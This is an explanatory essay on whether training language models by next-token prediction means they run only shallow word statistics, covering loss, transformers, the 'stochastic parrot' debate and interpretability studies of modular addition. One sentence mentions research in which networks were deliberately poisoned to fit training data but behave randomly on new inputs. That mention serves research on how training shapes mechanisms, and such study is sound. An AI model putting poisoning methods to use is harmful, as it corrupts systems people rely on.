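# Does a simple training objective mean a simple mechanism? Next-token prediction and what language models learn

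## Next-token prediction and the system it trains

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This task, called next-token prediction, is the starting point for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because the task is so simple, many people conclude that the resulting systems do only shallow statistics, predicting from how often words occur together without representing what the text is about. Others reply that a task is different from the computation that performs it, and that predicting human writing well may require much more than word counts. Judging between these views requires knowing what the task is, how training works and what it produces.

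The prediction task predates today's language models. Around 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a passage letter by letter, correcting each miss before they went on, to measure how much information English carries. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), reproduces one of these games. The passage opens "The room was not very light", and the player correctly guessed every letter of "the" but only the last letter of "room". Misses cluster at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations are possible. The textbook presents training a language model as the same game, played by a neural network.

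### Tokens and probabilities

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary commonly has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries. A frequent English word is usually a single token, often with the space before it attached. Rarer words, and words in many other languages, break into several tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

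Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. It computes these probabilities from raw scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 using a fixed formula called the softmax, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The output is always a whole distribution, and picking one word from it is a separate step.

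### Prediction loss

To train such a model, or to compare two of them, one needs a single number for how well the probabilities fit a text. The usual choice is prediction loss, also known as cross-entropy. For each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, take the logarithm to base 2 and reverse the sign. Then average over all T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(actual token | the text before it)

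The loss, measured in bits, is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1. It is one bit at a probability of 1/2, two bits at 1/4, and one more bit for each further halving, without limit.

If a text begins "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are", a model that assigned "are" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.74 bits on that word, and one that assigned it 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits. The loss depends only on this probability. Grammar isn't scored separately, so the first model's loss is the same whether it assigned the remaining 0.4 to "were" or to "refrigerator".

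The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Lowering the loss on a text is therefore the same as raising the probability the model gives it. The logarithm also penalizes misplaced certainty. If half of all texts with the cabinet opening continue with "are" and half with "were", a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of exactly 1 bit on that word, while a model that gives "are" 0.9 and "were" 0.1 averages 1.74 bits. Matching the true proportions gives the lowest average, but even a perfect predictor still loses 1 bit because the opening does not settle the tense.

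### Prediction by counting

The simplest way to obtain such probabilities is to count how often each word follows another. Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do". A bigram model, which uses only the previous word, gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I", which means a loss of 0.58 bits whenever "am" does follow. No other table of bigram probabilities gives the training text a lower prediction loss than the one obtained by counting. A trigram model uses the previous two words, and an n-gram model uses the previous n − 1.

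With a larger corpus, the counts become informative. The textbook gives word-pair counts from 9,332 sentences that people put to an old system for answering questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. In these sentences, "want" follows "i" 827 times out of 2,533, a probability of 0.33. The counts reflect English grammar, since the word after "to" is usually a verb, and also what people in Berkeley like to eat, since "Chinese" follows "want" more often than "English" does.

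When they hear that a machine predicts words statistically, many people picture this kind of model, a very large table of phrases and their frequencies. In the cabinet sentence, a bigram model uses only "cabinet", a singular noun, and so wrongly favours "is". A four-word window includes "keys", but adding one adjective ("the keys to the old cabinet") pushes it out again. Longer windows run short of data, because people keep writing new sentences, and even the entire web is too small for counting whole sentences. In the restaurant corpus, most word pairs have a count of zero, even among eight words that the textbook picked because they go together.

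### Transformers and attention

Modern language models use a neural network in place of the n-gram model's table. A neural network consists of layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes on the output. The weights and some additive constants are the network's parameters. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion on any one token.

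Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers (7,168 of them in DeepSeek's larger model), which is initially the same wherever that token occurs. Each layer then revises the vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward step processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

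At each position, an attention layer computes three short lists of numbers, called the "query", the "key" and the "value". It compares the position's query with the keys from that position and every earlier one. The better a key fits the query, the more weight its position receives. The weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, so that different heads can follow different relations between words. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the average computed at "it" draws mainly on "chicken" and "road", the two nouns that "it" might refer to.

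In the cabinet sentence, attention can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the network produces probabilities for the verb, however many adjectives stand between. Linguists use this opening to test models by comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is". A system that simply made the verb agree with the nearest noun, "cabinet", would favor "is". Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a large body of such experiments suggests that modern models' predictions follow grammatical structure.

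### Training

Nobody writes the weights by hand. They begin as random numbers, and training sets them by repeating a short cycle:

1. Run the network over a batch of real text, which yields a probability distribution at every position.
2. Compute the prediction loss from the tokens that actually followed.
3. Calculate, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. This collection of slopes is the gradient, and an algorithm called backpropagation obtains all of it in one backward pass through the network.
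4. Move every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and take the next batch.

*Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of what small language models can learn about arithmetic, describes a modest training run. The network has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and training took two days on two graphics processors. Each of the 98,000 updates used 480 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 48 billion predictions. The final loss on ordinary web text was 2.99 in natural-logarithm units, or 4.3 bits. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in twenty would have the same loss. Large models go through the same cycle on far more text, trillions to tens of trillions of tokens by Jurafsky and Martin's figures.

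If the network assigns too little probability to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", training slightly changes a great many weights. Together, these changes make "are" more probable there, and they also alter the predictions for many other sentences. The correction contains no rule about plural subjects. The network then predicts the next token from the true text, whatever it had predicted before, a practice engineers call teacher forcing.

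The word "next" can make a correction seem to reach less far than it does. Through attention, the vector computed at "keys" feeds into the predictions at every later position in the passage. When one of those predictions is poor, the gradient runs back along the same path and changes the computation at "keys" as well. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* emphasizes that training tunes the computation at each token to be useful for all the tokens that follow, sometimes tens of thousands of them. Some developers also add a target further ahead. DeepSeek's smaller model has a "multi-token prediction depth" of 1, which means its training also scores a prediction of the token after the next.

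### Four meanings of "next-token predictor"

The phrase "next-token predictor" runs together an objective, a training process, a trained network and a way of generating text.

The objective is the quantity that training reduces, here the prediction loss. Its formula uses only the predicted probabilities and the text that actually occurred. The same formula applies to a table of bigram counts and to a transformer, and the score does not depend on how either produced its probabilities.

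Training is a search guided by the objective. It involves details that the objective's formula doesn't specify, such as the random starting point, the order of examples, the step size and when the developers stop. Training is over by the time most people use the model, and a chatbot normally doesn't compute a loss or change its weights when it answers a question.

Training produces a network with a fixed set of weights that turns any context into a distribution over tokens. "Next-token predictor" accurately describes the network's inputs and outputs. Its mechanism is the organized computation that produces those outputs from the inputs. Millière and Buckner similarly separate evidence about the architecture, objective and data, which can be stated before training begins, from evidence about the trained model's behaviour and internal processing, which can be obtained only by examining the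 model.

To generate text, a program runs the network in a loop. It takes the distribution, selects a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, the program selects "all" after "So long and thanks for", and the network then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The selection rule is not part of the network. Jurafsky and Martin explain that always taking the most likely token produces dull and repetitive prose, while drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities selects too many odd words from the long tail of rare tokens. A common compromise is to divide the raw scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Changing the temperature therefore changes the text without changing the weights. A program can also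 use the network without the loop, for instance by checking whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability after a film review.

*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026), a mathematical treatment, describes training and generation as complementary uses of a single probabilistic model. Training estimates the probabilities, and generation repeatedly samples from them. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) points out that the network predicts each token from the true preceding text during training, but from its own earlier output, including any mistakes, during generation.

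A network trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. It continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training further adjusts the same weights, using chosen examples of good responses, human ratings, or tasks whose answers a program can check. The chatbots most people have used are post-trained, so next-token prediction is only the first part of their training.

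## The argument from a simple objective to a shallow mechanism

People usually make the inference from next-token prediction to shallow statistics in a single remark, such as "it's just autocomplete". Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers trained the model only to predict the next token.
2. Predicting the next token is a simple objective.
3. A system trained on a simple objective does nothing beyond what the objective names, or meets it by simple means.
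4. Therefore, the model does only shallow statistics. It predicts from how often words occur together, and nothing inside it stands for what the text is about.

Premise 1 is true of base models. Chatbots also go through post-training, but we can accept the premise for now. Premise 2 is true of the formula for prediction loss, which fits on one line. But calculating the loss also requires a text, and the model that most closely matches how people write gets the best score. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), calls the distribution that a model has to match "unimaginably complex". The shortness of the formula therefore doesn't imply that scoring well is easy.

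### Two readings of premise 3

Premise 3 joins two claims with an "or", and they need different defences.

If "does" refers to outputs, it is hard to deny that a model does nothing beyond what its objective specifies. But a table of word-pair counts and a transformer produce the same kind of output, and only the table works by looking up counts. To conclude that the model uses only shallow statistics, one must also assume that a complete description of the task is a complete description of the computation, a step that philosophers call the redescription fallacy. The simplicity of the objective is also irrelevant on this reading, because the claim would be just as true of a model trained on a forty-page scoring rule.

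The claim that a model meets a simple objective by simple means is about the mechanism, so it can support the conclusion that the mechanism is shallow. It is a generalization about what training produces, so a defender needs evidence that training on objectives with short formulas tends to produce simple computations. Even with that evidence, a simple mechanism need not be shallow. The schoolbook rule for adding two numbers is short, and a system that followed it would be adding. A table of all the sums in the training text would be a shallower mechanism, though far longer than the rule.

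The inference is most persuasive when nobody separates the claim about outputs from the claim about simple means. The claim about outputs is nearly certain, but only the claim about simple means would settle what the mechanism is, and that claim is far from certain.

### Four conclusions from "it just predicts"

People also draw different conclusions from the same remark.

| Conclusion about | Typical statement | What it needs |
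|---|---|---|
| Outputs | "It only ever produces probabilities for tokens." | The network's design, with no premise about training |
| Training history | "Nobody trained it to do anything else." | Premise 1 alone |
| Mechanism | "Inside, there are only word statistics." | All three premises, with premise 3 read as a claim about simple means, and the assumption that simple means are shallow |
| Understanding or mind | "It doesn't understand or believe anything." | A further premise about what understanding or belief requires |

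The conclusion about outputs would hold even for a network whose weights someone had set by hand. The conclusions about mind and mechanism don't imply each other. A network might contain a detailed internal model of a city and still believe nothing, if belief requires a body or a way of checking what one says. Conversely, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, ask whether statistical correlations on a vast enough scale could serve the same function as human understanding, or be a nonhuman form of it.

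In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander calls the emphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels". He was replying to readers who accepted that chatbots get further training but saw it as extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. He answers that, on the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sensory data. His point about levels does not depend on the contested theory of the brain behind this comparison.

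In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why a reductive description of a language model should stop at "token predictor" rather than go on to "number cruncher", since the model only does linear algebra. They answer that a thing's function depends on what its makers optimized it for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer started refining it for play. WD-40 is still a product for displacing water, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that purpose. Similarly, training on next-token prediction makes a network a token predictor, and further training to answer questions makes it a question answerer too. By this argument, a base model is only a token predictor. But the argument concerns what to call a system, and doesn't establish what mechanism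 either kind of model uses.

Their other argument is that the training objective alone explains too little. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice would both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model knows who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. That is correct, but a table of word counts from baseball books would also be better on baseball than on eggs, so the example doesn't show whether the model relies on shallow statistics or some other mechanism.

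### Stochastic parrots

The best-known deflationary phrase for a language model is "stochastic parrot", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, using probabilities of how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper concerns other problems with ever larger models, including their energy use, the biases in their training text and the harm that fluent but unaccountable text can do.

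Their main reason is that a language pairs forms with meanings, and the training text contains only the forms. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended this argument at length in an earlier paper, known for its thought experiment about an octopus. Bender and colleagues add that people who talk to each other have communicative intentions and keep track of what the other person knows. The training text never included sharing thoughts with a listener, they argue, so a model's output cannot rest on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. They also cite tests that language models failed once researchers removed cues that gave away the answers.

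This reasoning doesn't depend on the objective being simple, since it would apply to any system trained on text alone, however elaborate its scoring rule. It also doesn't depend on predicting the next word, because Bender and colleagues include models that fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides.

Their conclusion makes claims about both mind and mechanism, and the argument from form does not support both equally well. Communicative intent belongs to a speaker's mind, and a system could represent many facts about the world without having any such intent. Whether a network contains a model of the world depends on its internal states. The absence of meanings from the training data rules out such a model only if text carries too little information about the world to build one.

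Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "stochastic parrot" and "just a next-token predictor" are separate criticisms. A mechanism that predicts words might in principle also be sensitive to their meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words.

### Shanahan's "engineering fact"

The sentences closest to the crude inference are in Shanahan's paper. In one of them, Shanahan says that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence ...". When someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", Shanahan writes, they are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question.

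Shanahan then considers the objection that models must do more than "just" predict tokens, because they sometimes solve reasoning problems that were not in their training data. Shanahan replies that next-token prediction is "an engineering fact" about what a model does, and that it is remarkable how much it suffices for. This conclusion is about outputs. In the same passage, Shanahan denies that models cut and paste fragments of their training text, and suggests that a large model can acquire a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns. For example, after a line that turns "brink, brank" into "brunk" and another that turns "spliffy, splaffy" into "spluffy", the likely completion for "crick, crack" is "cruck", even though a table of familiar word sequences would have no entry for it.

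The paper also considers whether training might find internal mechanisms that deserve names like "knowledge" and "belief", if such mechanisms are the best way to predict. Shanahan replies that a bare model, whatever has emerged inside it, has no contact with an external reality against which to measure its words. He does not reply that the objective is too simple to produce such mechanisms. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that a system with the first kind of knowledge must lack anything like the second.

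A thought experiment near the end of the paper even counts against reasoning from the objective. Shanahan imagines training a model from scratch on human approval alone. An astronomical number of raters would reward the first accidental "he said" or "the cat" in a stream of random tokens. After an absurdly long time, the model would have abilities comparable to those of one trained on next-token prediction. Shanahan concludes that what the finished model is like matters more than how it was produced.

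Grzankowski and colleagues nevertheless cite Shanahan as having explicitly laid out the view that models are just next-token predictors, which they call popular among AI modelers. In a reply, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects that reading and regrets having written several sentences that invite it. Shanahan says that "just" was never meant as a metaphysical claim, and that it would have been better to write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction than that they can be "reduced to" it. Shanahan is asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. For Shanahan, it applies most naturally to a creature that can check whether a pot is full of water and change what it says accordingly. A bare model is furthest from this, a chatbot is somewhat closer, and systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot are closer still. The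 need for caution in using the word shrinks at each step, even though the training objective can stay the same.

### Bender and Mitchell in 2026

Bender's recent writing is mainly about vocabulary and responsibility. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (January 2026), Bender and Inie object to saying that a chatbot "told" someone something or "lied", because these verbs imply that it can and wants to communicate. They argue that such wording also hides the people who build and use the system, and that nobody is accountable for the text it outputs. They recommend describing what a system is "good for" rather than what it is "good at". They also hold that a system would not be intelligent even if it flawlessly performed a task associated with intelligence, so better test scores would not change their position. Like Shanahan's, their argument concerns the mind and how we should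 talk about these systems, so a discovery about mechanism would not affect much of it.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised programmers not to name a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and then seeing whether they could convince anybody that it implemented some part of understanding. His advice also applies to deflationary labels, since calling a network a "predictor" does not establish how it predicts.

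Bender writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that one type of algorithm may suit many tasks, but any given system trained on a specific task is specialized for that task. This claim is about the range of tasks a system can do. A specialized system can still have an intricate mechanism, as a chess program does.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is skeptical for different reasons. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says AI systems have "emergent computations that are not easy to find" and hopes researchers who study the insides of networks will find them. This is close to the opposite of conclusion 4. Her doubts concern the evidence for humanlike ability. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was reading unconscious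 signals in the questioner's face. Mitchell describes an AI system that did well at answering questions about scientific diagrams and could still answer them when researchers withheld the diagrams. She also says chatbots write coherent short stories but then often fail in odd ways when asked about them.

Mitchell addresses the training objective more directly in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, which suggests that language models' uneven abilities arguably result from their being networks trained to mimic human language. Humans, by contrast, are "active seekers of information, not passive predictors of next tokens". Mitchell argues that learning from text alone leaves out having a body, intervening in the world and caring what happens. Part of the evidence is a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that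 five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Every model they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did substantially worse. Mitchell infers from such errors that any world models inside these systems are unlike ours, which leaves open whether the systems have world models at all.

### Word statistics as the default guess

The inference is much harder to dismiss if its defender doesn't claim certainty. The defender can accept that a simple objective does not guarantee a shallow mechanism, but still argue that word statistics should be the default guess about how a model works, because a model can so easily get much of its predictive accuracy from them.

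Calculating the prediction loss supports the part about reward. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits at every position. In the Berkeley restaurant sentences, counting word pairs gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i", so the loss is only 1.6 bits when "want" follows, a reduction of 14 bits from remembering one frequency. Learning structure lowers the average loss much less. In the earlier example of "The keys to the cabinet", raising the probability of "are" from 0.1 to 0.6 saved 2.6 bits. If sentences that need this kind of long-distance agreement appeared once in every thousand tokens, learning to handle them would lower the average loss by less than 0.003 bits. Training follows whatever reduces the loss, so one would expect the model to learn the frequencies first.

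Experience with neural networks also supports the guess. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument and picks the statement that fits it. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The options are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, scored near human level. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When they removed this cue from the test, BERT's score fell to about chance.

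This is good evidence that networks use simple cues when they are available, but weaker evidence about next-token prediction. BERT had further training on the test's own examples, a small collection in which a few words gave away many answers. No comparable shortcut works across the whole web, since even word frequencies, which help nearly everywhere in ordinary text, leave much of it unpredicted.

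A default guess also has to respond to evidence, and Bayes' rule describes how:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if shallow) / P(evidence if not shallow)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a model relies on shallow statistics. If the model passes a test that a shallow system would pass 80% of the time and a deeper one 90% of the time, the odds fall only slightly, to about 3.6 to 1. If it instead passes a controlled test that a shallow system would pass only 5% of the time and a deeper one still 90% of the time, the odds become 4.5 to 1 against shallow statistics. High scores on uncontrolled tests therefore deserve little weight, as Mitchell argues, but one well-designed experiment can reverse a fairly confident initial belief.

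For the argument to work, the shallow hypothesis has to rule something out. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that very large models can encode so many correlations that any test might contain some of them, allowing near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. This is a reason to distrust test scores, and they call for methods that reveal the mechanisms. But if "word statistics" includes every regularity that a network could extract from text, then no result could count against the hypothesis, and it no longer describes a shallow mechanism. The hypothesis is informative only in the narrow sense of conclusion 4.

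The default should also weaken as the loss falls. Early in training, most of the available improvement comes from learning frequencies. Once a network has learned them, it can lower its loss further only by using something they leave out. Each remaining gain is tiny when averaged over all text, but developers continue training for trillions of tokens, and the gradient adds up these gains from an enormous number of passages.

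## Why an objective does not fix the mechanism that meets it

The prediction loss depends only on the probabilities a network gives. Two networks that give the same probabilities throughout the training text therefore have the same loss, even if one retrieves stored phrases and the other works out each answer from a rule. They may behave very differently on other text, which the loss does not cover.

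Suppose the training examples are sums on a twelve-hour clock, such as 10 + 3 = 1 and 7 + 8 = 3. A table of these examples and a system that adds both have zero loss on them. But if 9 + 5 was not among the examples, the system that adds still answers 2, while the table has no entry for it.

Neural networks can work like the table. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that networks can memorize the answers to millions of examples that researchers labelled at random, where there is no rule to find. They compare this with Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which converses as well as an adult by looking up every reply in a huge stored list. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent, because of how it arrives at its replies. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope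 and colleagues, 2024) mentions a starker case, in which researchers deliberately "poisoned" networks so that they had zero loss on the training examples but behaved randomly on new ones.

A model can also learn the deeper of two rules that fit its training text equally well. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner describe language models whose training text always had the subject right next to its verb. In such text, the verb agrees with both its subject and the nearest noun, so both rules give the same loss. When researchers tested the models on new sentences with many words between subject and verb, the models made the verb agree with the subject.

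### What else selects the mechanism

When several mechanisms fit equally well, factors other than the loss determine which one the network learns. The most important are the data, the architecture, the network's capacity, the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) and the length of training. The random starting weights can matter too.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives two examples of how training data affects what a model learns. In the first, transformers trained on artificial sequences became able to learn from examples in their input only when the training data had items that came in bursts and a long tail of rare classes. In the second, researchers used the same objective to train three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text, and the filtering removed knowledge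 that served as a stand-in for dangerous biology.

Architecture and capacity limit which mechanisms a network can learn. A bigram table cannot use a subject six words back, however long it is trained. A network with few weights cannot store many separate answers. The optimizer and the length of training affect which of the possible mechanisms the network learns, and whether it has time to replace an early one.

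### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner describe the redescription fallacy, in which someone starts from the fact that pretraining minimizes next-token prediction error, infers that predicting tokens is all a language model does, and concludes that it cannot have sophisticated capabilities such as reasoning. They argue that this reasoning overlooks the later training that optimizes most models for other functions, and that it confuses the objective that shaped a system with "a complete description of what that system does".

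The point about later training does not apply to base models, which have had none. The more important point here is that confusing a system's training objective with a description of the system is a mistake for any trained system. A model that translates a sentence is also predicting tokens, and both descriptions can be true.

Exposing the fallacy does not show that language models can reason or that their mechanisms are deep, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Millière and Buckner accept that some things can be known before training, such as the limits that can be proved, using complexity theory, on what a transformer can compute under various constraints. But they conclude that for most questions about what a model can do, researchers have to study the trained model.

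### A network that learned trigonometry

Researchers have done this most completely for small networks that perform addition modulo p, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. An ordinary clock adds hours this way, with p = 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the prime p = 113, so 100 + 50 = 37.

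There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained a transformer on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 feedforward units. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, and its output was a probability for each of the 113 possible answers. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples.

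The network soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". An earlier group had discovered it in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what was happening inside the network.

They found that the trained network works with angles. It places each number *a* on a circle, as the pair cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

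cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. This accounts for the remainder because adding 113 to a number leads back to the same point on the circle.

One circle would leave the answer uncertain. The network used five, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart. On the circle with steps of 14, an answer that is off by 8 lands 112 steps away, one short of a full lap, so its cosine is 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. If all five circles have equal weight, the cosines for that wrong answer add up to about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

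A tidy formula might merely resemble what the network does, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened:

- They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 feedforward units with values calculated from trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.
- They deleted individual frequencies (that is, circles) from the network's output scores. Deleting any of the five raised the loss substantially, while deleting any other did no harm.
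- They kept only the ten directions in the feedforward activity that carry the sines and cosines, and the loss fell by half. When they removed just those ten, it jumped to 7.6 bits, worse than the 6.8 bits of a uniform guess among 113 answers.

These results make it hard to maintain that the trigonometry is only in the eye of the researcher.

### How the mechanism changed while the loss stayed flat

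Nanda and colleagues then removed the five frequencies from the outputs of copies of the network saved during training. In the first 1,400 epochs, this barely hurt performance on the training examples, which means that the network was relying on memorized answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it hurt performance more and more, because the network increasingly depended on the circles. Yet the ordinary loss stayed flat throughout this period on both the training and test examples. The sudden improvement came only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network shed what it had memorized.

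For 8,000 epochs, one mechanism was replacing another with almost no change in the score that training was meant to improve. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, probably drove the replacement. The circular mechanism needed less total weight than the memorized answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalized, and with less of it they took much longer. With enough examples, the delay disappeared, and the losses on training and test examples fell together.

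Weight decay could be counted as part of the objective, since training also pushes down the size of the weights. The objective would then cover more than the model's outputs, but it still wouldn't specify circles or cosines, and nobody could have deduced the finished mechanism from a preference for small weights.

The experiment is a clear counterexample to premise 3 as a universal rule. The network was trained with the same kind of loss as a language model, yet it ended up with neither a table of frequencies nor a set of stored examples. But the experiment doesn't establish what happens in a model trained on human writing. Every sum has a single correct answer, the rule has no exceptions, and the network went through the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Human text has many acceptable continuations, and its regularities are messy and overlapping. Nanda and colleagues also caution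 that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task that a single circuit can solve, whereas larger models use many circuits for harder tasks.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always find the same solution to this task. They used 59 in place of 113 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight all positions equally. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but the researchers concluded that the two then computed the answer in different ways.

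According to Zhong and colleagues, the standard network adds the two angles, as a person does when reading a clock. They call this the Clock algorithm. It requires multiplying the inputs together, which attention makes possible. The network with fixed attention instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers and determines which slice of the disc contains it, as if the disc were a pizza. This Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which feedforward layers compute easily.

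The Pizza algorithm has a weakness when its two inputs are directly opposite each other. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza algorithm's results should therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are, while the Clock's do not.

The researchers tested this by editing the networks so that only one circle remained. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy dropped to 33% overall and to zero when the inputs were certain distances apart. With three circles, it recovered to 91%, because each circle works at distances where others fail. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on distance in this way, and it reached 100% with three circles. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula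 for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention gradually. The networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some appeared to run both algorithms at once. By a strict measure, only about a third of the one-layer networks and around a tenth of the deeper ones used circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks added.

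### Later disputes about the two algorithms

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the Clock and the Pizza are implementations of the same general strategy rather than different algorithms. The strategy resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct one. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of one to four layers, and the number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

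Seven months later, a team including several of the same researchers downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and examined the feedforward units belonging to each circle as a group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). The network that had been labelled a Clock had the same disc-shaped pattern as the Pizza network. The two designs were also nearly indistinguishable across hundreds of further networks, and the team concludes that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. A third design, which keeps the two inputs separate instead of adding them, produced a different pattern, shaped like a torus (the surface of a doughnut). But a disc is a flattened projection of that torus, and the team takes this as evidence that all the designs use one family of solutions.

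The number of mechanisms therefore depends partly on how finely one describes them. Whoever is right, knowing the objective was not enough to settle the question. These researchers agreed about the task, the objective and the networks' perfect accuracy, but still disagreed for years about what the networks were doing.

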